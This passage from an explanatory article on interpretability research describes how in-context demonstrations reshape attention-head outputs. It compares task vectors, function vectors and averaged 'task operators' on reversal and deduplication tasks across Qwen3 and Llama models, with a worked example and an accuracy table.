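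The researchers added the vectors one at a time in Idefics2, a model that answers questions about images, to find out what each contributes. Before injection, the right answer often already ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. The context vector made the right answer rank first more often but rarely changed the output. With the readout vector alone, the model began to answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mostly draw out answers the model already holds, which is again selection rather than learning a new mapping.

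It is less clear that the second vector is essential. On the 18 text tasks, the pair beat a single trained vector by 27.5 to 43.7 points, depending on how much the two sets of gradients disagreed. But that single vector had to work for almost every token in the prompt, which limits how well it can suit any one of them. In the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B described earlier, which used a different set of tasks, a trained vector placed only at the final position in a middle layer did better than eight demonstrations.

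### Changing what each head does

Demonstrations also take attention away from the query, an effect that no added vector can copy. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of it. Let $\alpha_i$ be a head's attention to position $i$, $v_i$ the value it copies from there, and $C$ the set of positions in the demonstrations. The head's output is

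$$u = \sum_{i \notin C} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{i \in C} \alpha_i v_i = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head's output would be if it attended only to tokens outside the demonstrations, in the same proportions. $w$ is the share of attention that those tokens actually receive, and $b$ is what the head copies from the demonstrations.

Suppose a head at the last arrow of "hot → cold, up → down, big →" puts 40% of its attention on "cold", 40% on "down", and 10% each on "big" and the arrow. Then $w = 0.2$. In the bare prompt "big →", the same head would divide all its attention between "big" and the arrow, and write $u'$ five times as strongly as in the full prompt. A function vector adds the missing part but doesn't reduce $u'$.

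A *task operator* does both. Xiong and colleagues record $w$ and $b$ for every head and average them over 32 prompts with eight demonstrations each. They then apply the averages to a prompt without demonstrations, in every layer, at the template tokens, the query tokens and each new token of the answer. The averages are fixed, but $w$ multiplies the head's output for the current query, so the change differs between queries.

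The benefit is greatest on tasks with longer answers. The table shows accuracy on reversing a sequence and on removing repeated items from one. Without demonstrations or injection, every model scores zero.

| Model and task | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reverse | 43.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reverse | 67.2% | 9.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
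| Llama 3.2 3B, reverse | 21.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 48.4% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, remove repeats | 24.2% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, remove repeats | 76.6% | 9.4% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, remove repeats | 33.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, remove repeats | 37.5% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% |

Restricting the operator to certain positions shows where the advantage comes from. In Qwen3 4B, applying it only at the template tokens kept accuracy within a point of the full operator's on translation, grammar and upper case. On reversal, accuracy fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. It fell to 8.6% when only the query's tokens were left out, and to 18.0% when only the answer's tokens were. The changes that demonstrations make to the query therefore seem to be important for reversal but dispensable for simple word tasks. The later tokens of an answer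 also need an intervention, as Li and colleagues found when the effect of a single injection faded over several words.

Xiong and colleagues also tested the two parts of the operator separately at the template tokens. With only the scaling or only the addition, accuracy was zero on all five word and sequence tasks, and they conclude that neither part is sufficient. But addition alone is sometimes sufficient, since a function vector, which is purely additive, scored 94.5% on upper case in the same model. The addition-only test probably failed because adding an average to every head in every layer, without scaling anything down, pushes the model's states too far from normal.

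A language model's training data probably includes examples of reversing a sequence and removing repeats, so these results don't show that an operator can convey a new rule. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues tested mixed directions or arbitrary categories. An averaged operator would probably struggle with both, just as a fixed vector can't replace a lookup, because $b$ is the same for every query.
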